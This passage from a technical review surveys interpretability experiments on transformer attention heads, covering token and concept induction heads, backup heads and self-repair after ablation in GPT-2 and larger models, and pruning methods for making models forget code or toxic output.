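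The idea comes from research on reading. People can sound out a word letter by letter or recognize it whole, and a brain injury can damage only the letter-by-letter route. In 1966 the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". If models are similar, a model without its token heads should keep the meaning of a text but get the wording wrong.

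### Scoring heads on the rest of a word

To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used words and names that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer cuts into "w", "ax" and "wing". They scored each head in three steps:

1. They built a prompt from a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". Because of the repetition, "ax" is now a likely next token.
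2. They replaced everything in the first half with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy. Call this corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$.
3. They ran the corrupted prompt again, but took one head's output at the token just before the final "w" from the original run, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

A head that copies only the next token would supply "w" at that point, and the prompt already contains it. If "ax" becomes more likely, the head's output must contain information about the rest of the word. With $c_2$ as the word's second token, the concept score is

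$$S_{\text{concept}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Bigl[P\bigl(c_2 \mid \tilde{p};\ h := h_{\text{original}}\bigr) - P\bigl(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

averaged over 1,024 names and terms from a dataset of facts. The token score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the rise in the probability of the first one.

A head could also get a high concept score by copying several tokens at once, whatever they mean. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names.

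All these effects are small, however. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and its score is about ten times that of the next head. A ranking based on such small differences is unreliable unless other evidence supports it.

Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to collect a word's meaning at its last token. In Llama-2-7B, the token score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept score correlated with attention to the end of the word (0.44). The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, though each model has a few heads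 that rank high on both.

### Ten-word lists

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with a list of ten numbered words, followed by a second numbered list that gives counterparts for the first nine. The prompt ends after the number 10, and the model has to supply the last counterpart. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right. In the tasks where the two lists differ, they left out pairs that begin with the same token, so that plain copying wouldn't be scored as correct translation. Each task has 1,024 prompts, and the translation lists cover five languages.

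They removed the top heads in one ranking and then, separately, the top heads in the other, increasing the number step by step. The replacement was each head's average output over 1,024 random documents. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Example | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | exSh → exSh | Accuracy collapses | No effect |
| Copying English words | recover → recover | Stays high | Stays high |
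| Capitalizing | recover → RECOVER | Stays high | Stays high |
| Translation into English | chiens → dogs | Stays high | Large drop |
| Synonyms | dangerous → hazardous | Stays high | Large drop |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Stays high | Large drop |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads removed. The paper plots accuracy relative to the intact model, so the synonym curve looks as reliable as the others even though the model does poorly on synonyms with no heads removed.

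This is a double dissociation, so one task being more fragile than the other can't explain it. The paper includes no control that removes random heads for these tasks, but each set of heads serves as a control for the other because both sets are the same size and have a demonstrated role in copying.

The result for the concept heads is more surprising than the result for the token heads. Feucht and colleagues chose the token heads for their effect on copying random tokens, so the nonsense task is nearly the same test. They chose the concept heads using prompts that repeat names word for word, with no translation or synonyms. Yet removing these heads damages translation and leaves the copying of English words intact, which is much stronger evidence that they deal with meaning.

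English copying survives the removal of either set of heads, presumably because the remaining route can still do it. If these are the only two routes, removing both sets together should make English copying fail too. The paper reports only removing each set separately.

Word length could be a confound, because the concept score depends on words with several tokens. Feucht and colleagues repeated some of the ablations in Llama-2-7B with words of one, two and three tokens. The separation was clearest for longer words. Removing concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words, so token heads may help translate single-token words.

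### Cleaner in the Llama models than in OLMo and Pythia

All four models have 1,024 heads, so removing a given number takes the same share of each.

| Model | Training tokens | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed | Double dissociation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | Nonsense copying fails, meaning tasks hold | Meaning tasks fail, nonsense copying holds | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | over 15 trillion | Same | Same | Yes, but capitalizing seems to use both routes |
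| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion | Same | Meaning tasks fall most, but nonsense copying falls too | Only partly |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 trillion | Nonsense copying and meaning tasks both fall | Meaning tasks fall much more than surface tasks | Only partly |

The separation is imperfect in both OLMo and Pythia, but in opposite directions. In OLMo, some of the heads that rank high for concepts also seem to help copy arbitrary tokens. Consistent with this, the top heads in its two rankings overlap more than in the Llama models. Removing each set still does the most damage to its own kind of task, so the result remains evidence for two routes, but not for two separate sets of heads.

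Pythia is the more serious exception. Removing its token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, while English copying and capitalizing stayed relatively high, so the damage is not a general failure to use the lists. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of induction may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models.

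Some evidence supports this. Several of OLMo's top concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, so a model that stops training early might have heads that are still changing roles. But the pattern is less clear in Pythia, and longer training doesn't always go with better separation of the routes. OLMo trained on twice as much text as Llama-2-7B but separates them less well. Pythia also has a different architecture and different training data.

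Concept heads don't seem to need long training, either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found them in billion-parameter models trained with Pythia's data and settings on 41.7 billion tokens, about a seventh of what Pythia-6.9B received. Pythia-6.9B therefore probably had time to develop them, though separating them from token heads may take longer. Repeating the list ablations on a version of OLMo saved after about 0.3 trillion tokens would test this. Feucht and colleagues scored heads throughout OLMo's training but report ablations only for the finished model, so short training remains a plausible guess.

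### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues also looked at what models write when they can no longer copy word for word. They gave Llama-2-7B a sentence from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice, then had it write the sentence a third time with 32 token heads removed. Where the original ends "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb", the model wrote "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". It also changed "in many cases" to "many times" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure".

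Llama-3-8B did something similar with a short Python program. The original program used a loop to collect every second item of a list. After the removal, the model wrote a one-line list comprehension that does the same thing. None of the other three models produced an equivalent program.

The comparison with the patient who read CANARY as "parrot" is loose. Feucht and colleagues note on their project page that much of the rewording changes phrases, and only some of it replaces single words with synonyms. The effect also depends on how many heads are removed. They describe 32 as a sweet spot, because removing too many stops the copying altogether. With 32 removed, Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence became a statement that the comments were "in general, true". With 16 removed and a longer opening to continue from, Pythia kept nearly all the words but moved one phrase.

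Other prompts produced worse failures. Given a list of English words to repeat, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences that used the words, and OLMo wrote lines such as "English to French". These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often a paraphrase keeps the meaning. It also doesn't show that concept heads produce the paraphrases, which would require removing some concept heads as well.

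### Losing the word or losing the task

A model can fail to translate "chiens" because it has lost its representation of the word's meaning or its representation of the task, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. This matters because in both Llama models the top concept head is also the top function vector head, by a large margin. Yin and Steinhardt excluded function vector heads from their removals, but Feucht and colleagues did not, and they found that removing function vector heads also damages performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks.

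Transplanting outputs between prompts separated the two roles. One prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and another asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Moving the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt to the second could make the model produce the Chinese word for "child", which changed the meaning of its answer without changing the language. This worked best with about 80 heads, the same number that best separated translation from nonsense copying in the ablations.

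Moving the outputs of function vector heads had the opposite effect. Outputs from a French-to-English prompt made the model translate the word in a German-to-Russian prompt into English instead of Russian. This failed between the Spanish–Italian and Japanese–Chinese prompts. Still, the two sets of heads clearly do different things as groups, even if they share their strongest head. Repeating the list ablations without that head would show how much of the damage depends on it.

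Further evidence comes from the heads' weights. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the products of the output and value matrices of Llama-2-7B's top 80 concept heads. They used the sum to filter the model's internal vectors for words, then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the filter and 47% without it. A matrix built from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. These results show what information the heads can pass on, but the experiment removed no heads and used the same model and head rankings, so it isn't an independent replication.

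### Suppressing copying during training

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with less incentive for word-for-word copying by leaving a token out of the training loss whenever it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the text. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the model completed repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference (93.5%), so the drop in copying wasn't due to training on fewer tokens.

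At the end of training, accuracy (%) with five examples in the prompt included:

| Task | Is the answer in the prompt? | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | Yes | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Find the person's name in a sentence | Yes | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Sentiment | Usually, as an example's label | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Present to past tense | Rarely | 55.3 | 78.2 |
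| Country to capital | Rarely | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Translation into English, eight languages | Rarely | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Synonyms | Rarely | 1.2 | 2.4 |

On 34 tasks that require something other than copying, the two models scored about the same, 20.6% and 19.5%. When Şahin and colleagues made sure no example had the same answer as the question, the model with suppressed copying scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%.

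Tasks that depend on knowledge or grammar can therefore develop without strong word-for-word copying. The evidence is weakest for the tasks in the dual-route study, because both models score close to zero on synonyms and translation. A model that never learned to copy may also have organized its heads differently from one that learned to copy and then had heads removed.

### Retrieving a fact by its meaning

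The closest follow-up in newer models concerns facts buried in long texts. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used questions whose answers require understanding a sentence in the text. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote "Yuki", the person whom the text connects with it. Scores based on matching tokens miss such a head, because the token it attends to isn't the one it promotes. Gema and colleagues instead measured how much a head's output from each position $j$ raises the logit of the correct answer $y$:

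$$\phi_j^h = u_y \cdot \bigl(A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j\bigr),$$

where $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the answer's logit. The head's score is the total from the sentence that holds the fact, minus what a stretch of the same length contributes on average elsewhere in the text.

They ablated the top heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, so that the query no longer depended on the text. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Removing 50 heads chosen for literal copying left it at 0.292, and removing random heads never took it below 0.358. Removing heads chosen with the new score also caused severe damage in five other models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families.

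Removing heads that contributed just as strongly to the answer, but from other parts of the text, made little difference, so the damage didn't come simply from removing heads that promote the right word. Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic also stayed normal.

Those two controls don't involve finding anything in the prompt, so they can't show whether the removal would have spared literal retrieval. The experiment supports the claim that removing literal-copy heads leaves most retrieval by meaning intact, which is one half of a double dissociation. The evidence is also less certain for the individual heads than for the group. When Gema and colleagues instead ranked heads by transplanting their outputs, only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B stayed the same.

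*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* also suggests that removing repetition heads can leave a model's handling of meaning intact. It zeroed a set of these heads and used the model's internal vectors to check whether the heads most sensitive to concepts still arranged the test items in the same way in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the agreement between the two arrangements rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. Removing heads that respond to novelty lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and the agreement by 0.060.

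## Backup heads in GPT-2 and the repair of removed functions

In most of the removals described so far, the outputs of later layers could still change in response, so self-repair may have hidden part of the damage. Researchers know this problem best from one small task in GPT-2 small, which Li and Janson also used to compare replacement values.

### Three heads that copy a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then stop after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Their main measure was the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

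A simple rule solves the task: list the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced this rule to a circuit of 26 heads, in which three groups do the main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) fetch this information from the second "John". It makes later heads attend less to "John".
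3. Also at the last word, name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name, which raises its logit.

There are three name movers, two in one layer and one in the next. On average they put 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues tested whether they copy names in general by passing the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

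Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model's prediction is wrong.

### Removing the name movers costs 5%

Although the name movers write the answer, the margin fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name appears twice.

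After the removal, heads that had contributed little began to push the output towards "Mary". Wang and colleagues selected the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another group and named them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers in the intact model too. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two mostly follow "John". Both negative name movers pushed against the right name less than before, and one began to push towards it.

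Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 small from naming the indirect object could therefore find the right three heads, remove them and still fail. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of a network's activity to zero. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, which might encourage it to develop backups.

### Direct effect and total effect

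McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer.

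Their analysis separates two quantities. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. It is easy to calculate because the final residual stream is a sum, so one can convert a single term of that sum into logits. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is missing and everything after it runs again. If both are written as losses, then

$$\text{repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}.$$

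In the invented example below, an attention layer supports the answer "baseball":

| Contribution to the logit of "baseball" (invented) | Intact model | Attention layer 18 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| A late feed-forward layer | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Layer 18 has a direct effect of 2.0 on the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.8. Later layers repair the other 1.2, or 60% of the loss. Of this, 0.7 comes from an attention layer that now contributes more and 0.5 from a feed-forward layer that now subtracts less.

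McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though a removal can also break later layers that use the removed layer's output. When they removed layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Both kinds of repair in the table occurred. Later attention layers did more of the repair when early layers were removed, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from feed-forward layers that normally suppress the top answer.

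This rules out dropout as a necessary cause. The repair was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth, so ablation still identified important layers but underestimated their importance.

### Noisy repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads rather than whole layers, and used general training text rather than factual prompts. They tested several families of models, using samples of a million tokens for the smaller ones. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, the models repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers, though usually only in part, as in Chinchilla.

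The amount of repair varied greatly, so an average such as 70% is a poor guide to any single prompt. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the direct effect on another, in which case removing the head raised the logit of the correct token. Some heads had a large direct effect that was almost no help in predicting what removing them would do.

Part of the repair is a by-product of layer normalization. Before a transformer computes the logits, it divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Heads that support the right answer tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the vector. The divisor falls to $S'$, and everything that remains gets scaled up. If nothing else in the model changes, a head with direct effect $d$ on a token with logit $\ell$ produces the change

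$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,d .$$

With invented values of $\ell = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other head or neuron has responded.

Normalization explains why even heads with no layers after them can appear to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, zero ablation shrank the normalization divisor on every token they examined, while resampling shrank it on 91%.

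Feed-forward neurons account for another part of the repair. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to its output by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes most of the subtraction, so the logit falls by only about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

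However, the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so removing the same few neurons along with the head every time would probably not prevent the repair.

Rushing and Nanda also found that GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in ordinary text while the name movers are intact. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on only one kind of sentence. The researchers had the impression that the model doesn't compensate for removed induction heads. If so, earlier ablation experiments are less likely to have understated what induction heads do.

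### A reaction to damage, or a brake released

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the repair response is already present in the intact model, although the word "repair" suggests that it switches on when a part fails. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the margin between the two answers. They turned this signal down gradually instead of deleting it, passing through a neutral midpoint and continuing to the value it takes for the opposite answer.

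A component that switches on after damage would do nothing at first and then jump. The later components mostly followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Here $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the correct verdict, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal more as the signal gets stronger. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

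Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-2's backup heads as dormant in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but one of their experiments also shows a gradual response. They turned the three name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured, at each step, how much the margin fell when they also removed a backup head. The average drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with them off. The drop grew by almost the same amount each time, so there is no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

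Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures may both be right, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector as deleting it does. The straight-line account has been tested thoroughly on only one task, which has a one-word answer.

### Removing the main heads and the backups together

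Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers and the eight backups together, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. On the sentences they used, the intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group reduced the margin by 11 or 12%, and removing both reduced it by 51%. For random sets of the same size, the loss from removing both sets was about the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Each group compensates for the other's removal, so testing only one would make its heads seem to contribute little.

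Even with all 11 heads gone, GPT-2 small still got 71% of the sentences right. The heads' direct contributions to the margin show why. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, which had contributed 2.52, the combined contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads' combined contribution rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the list of backups. Some of it presumably came from the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already seen weaken.

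The list of eight was not meant to be complete, since Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off arbitrarily. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their 26-head circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the circuit's margin and the full model's differed by as much as 3.09, so heads outside the circuit must be able to affect the margin.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head with and without the name movers present, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking heads by their effect in the intact model and 50% for chance. A pruning method that ranks heads once, before removing any, will therefore miss most backups.

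They then removed the three name movers together with several different sets of eight heads. To measure side effects, they used the KL divergence to compare the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text before and after the removal. The KL divergence is zero if the predictions don't change.

| Removed along with the name movers | Accuracy on the name task (%) | Change on unrelated text (KL) |
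|---|---|---|
| The 8 known backups | 71.4 | 0.09 |
| The 8 heads whose effect grew most | 77.9 | 0.14 |
| The next 8 in that ranking | 55.2 | 0.86 |
| 8 heads with the highest gradient scores in the intact model | 18.0 | 0.47 |
| 8 random heads | not reported | 0.24 |

Only the fourth set came close to removing the skill, and it contained none of the known backups. A gradient score favours heads that matter in the intact model, so the set probably includes some of the S-inhibition heads. Without their signal, nothing steers the copying heads, name movers and backups alike, away from "John". Removing an input that all the copying heads share would be more effective than removing each backup in turn.

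This removal also changed predictions on unrelated text twice as much as removing random heads did. Removing the known backups had few side effects but left most of the skill intact. None of these removals eliminated the skill both thoroughly and selectively.

Gong and colleagues extended the method to induction heads in eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's top four induction heads and ten more heads chosen by the growth ranking. In all eight models, this damaged copying more than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. But in three of them, removing the next ten induction heads instead of the ten chosen by growth did more damage, so the search for hidden backups has less of an advantage for this skill.

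### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured repair on the name task in models of different sizes. Starting from the heads' direct contribution to the margin, they split the repair into three parts: suppressing heads that subtract less, other components that contribute more, and normalization. In GPT-2 XL, which is about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small, removing the ten strongest heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Suppressing heads supplied 0.32 and other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

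Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. Ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at the same direct loss, 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored 0.55 logits, leaving the margin slightly above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost.

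Suppressing heads take away about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression to ease. The other heads also respond less in the largest model. In a separate test with a direct loss of about 0.8 logits, the other heads in the smallest model offset roughly 80% of the loss that remained after suppression eased, while those in the largest offset only 9%. A second model family, OPT, showed the same overall trend.

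If this holds for other skills, removing heads from a large model shows more accurately what they do than removing them from GPT-2 small, and fewer backups interfere with removing a skill. But half a logit is a small loss, and all of these measurements come from one simple task. When McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model during factual recall, the model made up for about 70% of the damage. Size alone therefore can't predict how much a model will repair, and experimenters have to measure it for the specific skill and heads.

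## Pruning chosen to forget one domain and keep the rest

Most of the experiments so far removed heads to find out what they do. Making a model lose a skill is harder, because the pruning must destroy that skill, including its backups, and leave everything else working. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) designed a pruning method for this in *Dissecting Language Models* and tested it mainly on computer code. They call it machine unlearning, which usually means removing the influence of particular training examples, but here means removing an ability that a dataset exemplifies.

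### A ratio of two importances

The method needs two text datasets: a forget dataset that represents the skill to remove, and a retain dataset that represents what the model should keep. The researchers run the model on each dataset for about 100,000 next-token predictions and record how active every unit is.

In a feed-forward layer, a unit is a single neuron. In an attention layer, it is one number in the vector that a head gathers from earlier positions, before the output matrix is applied. A head in OPT-1.3B has 64 of these units. Deleting one means deleting the row of $W_V$ that produces it and the column of $W_O$ that multiplies it. The head still attends to the same positions but passes on slightly less information from them. The method can therefore prune part of a head, and a variant removes whole heads.

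Most units are close to zero most of the time, so Pochinkov and Schoots treat distance from zero as a sign that a unit carries information. They tried four statistics: how often the unit is positive, its mean absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The first doesn't suit attention units, which have no activation function to keep them near zero. Unlike the other three, the standard deviation measures only variation, so a unit that always equals 5 has a large mean absolute value but a standard deviation of zero.

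The mean absolute value worked most reliably. If $z_n(d)$ is the activity of unit $n$ on token $d$, the importance and the score are

$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Units with the highest scores go first. For a whole head, the importance is the mean or median over its units. (The paper's appendix puts the ratio for heads the other way up, in which case the lowest scores should presumably go first.)

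In the invented example below, an engineer can remove two of five units and wants the model to forget code. The scores use $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Unit (invented numbers) | Importance for code | Importance for general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.5 | 1.05 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.98 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.67 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.48 |

Ranking on code alone selects A and B. Both are about as active on general text as on code, so removing them would probably damage the model broadly. The ratio selects C and D. However, ratios can overrate units like D that are barely active on anything. Removing D would achieve little, but with $\epsilon = 0.01$ it would rank above C.

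The score also measures only how active a unit is, and a unit can be very active on code even if the model's predictions hardly depend on it. However, the score needs no backward pass, unlike Michel and colleagues' gradient score, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card.

Each pruning step removes 2% of the original units, measures activity again in the pruned model and recalculates the scores, so 50 steps remove every unit. Remeasuring is meant to catch backup units that take over when others are removed, but it helped only a little. Pruning from one fixed ranking did slightly better at first, though the difference was within the range of chance. Later, accuracy on code oddly rose again under the fixed ranking as more units were removed.

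### Code against general text, Python against other code

Pochinkov and Schoots tested OPT, Pythia, RoBERTa and Galactica (a Meta model for scientific text) in sizes from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The retain dataset was the Pile, a large, varied text collection. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so they filtered out the part labelled as GitHub. They measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

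In OPT-6.7B, pruning feed-forward neurons until accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 5% lowered accuracy on code by about 35%. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on the Pile had fallen by about 20%. By the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on the Pile had doubled, which is serious damage to a model meant to remain usable. The pruning clearly harms code more than the Pile, but if it stops at a loss on the Pile that most users would accept, the model still predicts code fairly well.

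The researchers also swapped the datasets, pruning to forget general text and keep code. This time, performance dropped more on general text. The two results form a double dissociation between broad domains, though in feed-forward neurons rather than attention heads.

Next-token accuracy also doesn't directly measure the ability to write a working program. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether the pruning removes knowledge of programming or only stops the model from handling text laid out like code.

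Removing Python while keeping other code worked less well. Preliminary runs with the same approach give a rough measure of how well pruning separates two abilities, from 0% if they fall together to 100% if one disappears before the other drops at all. Separation was about 65–75% for code and general text. For Python and code in general, it was 25–35% in models with 6.7 billion parameters and less than 10% in those with 125 million, where pruning by score looked almost the same as random removal.

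Some of this difficulty comes from the data. The Python dataset is a subset of the code dataset, and the paper doesn't mention filtering it out. If Python was left in, even removing it perfectly would lower the retain score. Programming languages also share features such as brackets, variable names and English comments, which a model is unlikely to learn separately for each language.

Results on two datasets don't show how pruning affects other tasks. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied the same idea to the feed-forward neurons of Mistral 7B and tracked dozens of other tasks. They pruned to reduce performance on one kind of text at a time, stopping when accuracy on it had dropped by about 20%. When they targeted code, accuracy stayed at 98% of its original value on Wikipedia and 99% on biology texts, but fell to 86% on Stack Exchange, which contains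 many programming questions.

The drop to 80% on formal logic exam questions and the rise to 118% on abstract algebra were less expected, but part of these changes may be noise because each exam has only about 100 questions. Noise can't explain the worst case, in which pruning to remove skill on philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% while accuracy on philosophy itself was still at 78%. An engineer who checked only philosophy and general text would have missed this drop.

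### Whole heads are the least selective target

To compare parts of a model, Pochinkov and Schoots subtracted the accuracy lost on the Pile from the accuracy lost on code and took the largest gap at any step. They measured accuracy in two ways. The stricter measure counts only the model's top guess, while the other counts any of its top ten guesses but ignores the 50 most common tokens, which are mostly punctuation and words like "the".

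| What they pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons, top guess | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 |
| Units inside heads, top guess | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Feed-forward neurons, top ten | 65.6 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Units inside heads, top ten | 37.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Whole heads, top ten | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.9 |

Feed-forward neurons separated code from text best in OPT and Galactica, while in Pythia they did about as well as the units inside heads. Whole heads came last in all three. (OPT and Galactica have identical values in two rows, which may be a copying error.)

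A likely reason is that a head's score averages over all its units. If five of a head's 64 units respond mainly to code and the rest respond to everything, the average barely reflects those five, and removing the head also removes the other 59. Pruning individual units avoids both problems.

Random removal can also produce a gap on this measure, because pruning may hurt performance on one dataset more than on the other, and each method is scored by its largest gap at any step. In the reverse task, keeping code and forgetting general text, some ways of pruning attention did worse than random removal. The gap of 15 to 19 points for whole heads is therefore weak evidence that the method found heads for code.

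Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout explains the difference between models, because OPT and Galactica were trained with it and Pythia was not. They had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate. But the three models also differ in their training data and activation functions, so a proper test would need two models that differ only in dropout.

Attention pruning did better at making models less offensive. In GPT-2 Large, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 6.5% of the units inside heads, chosen by comparing toxic with civil comments. Out of 1,000 replies to a single provocative prompt, the number of toxic replies fell from about 35 (3.5%) to 3 (0.3%), while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

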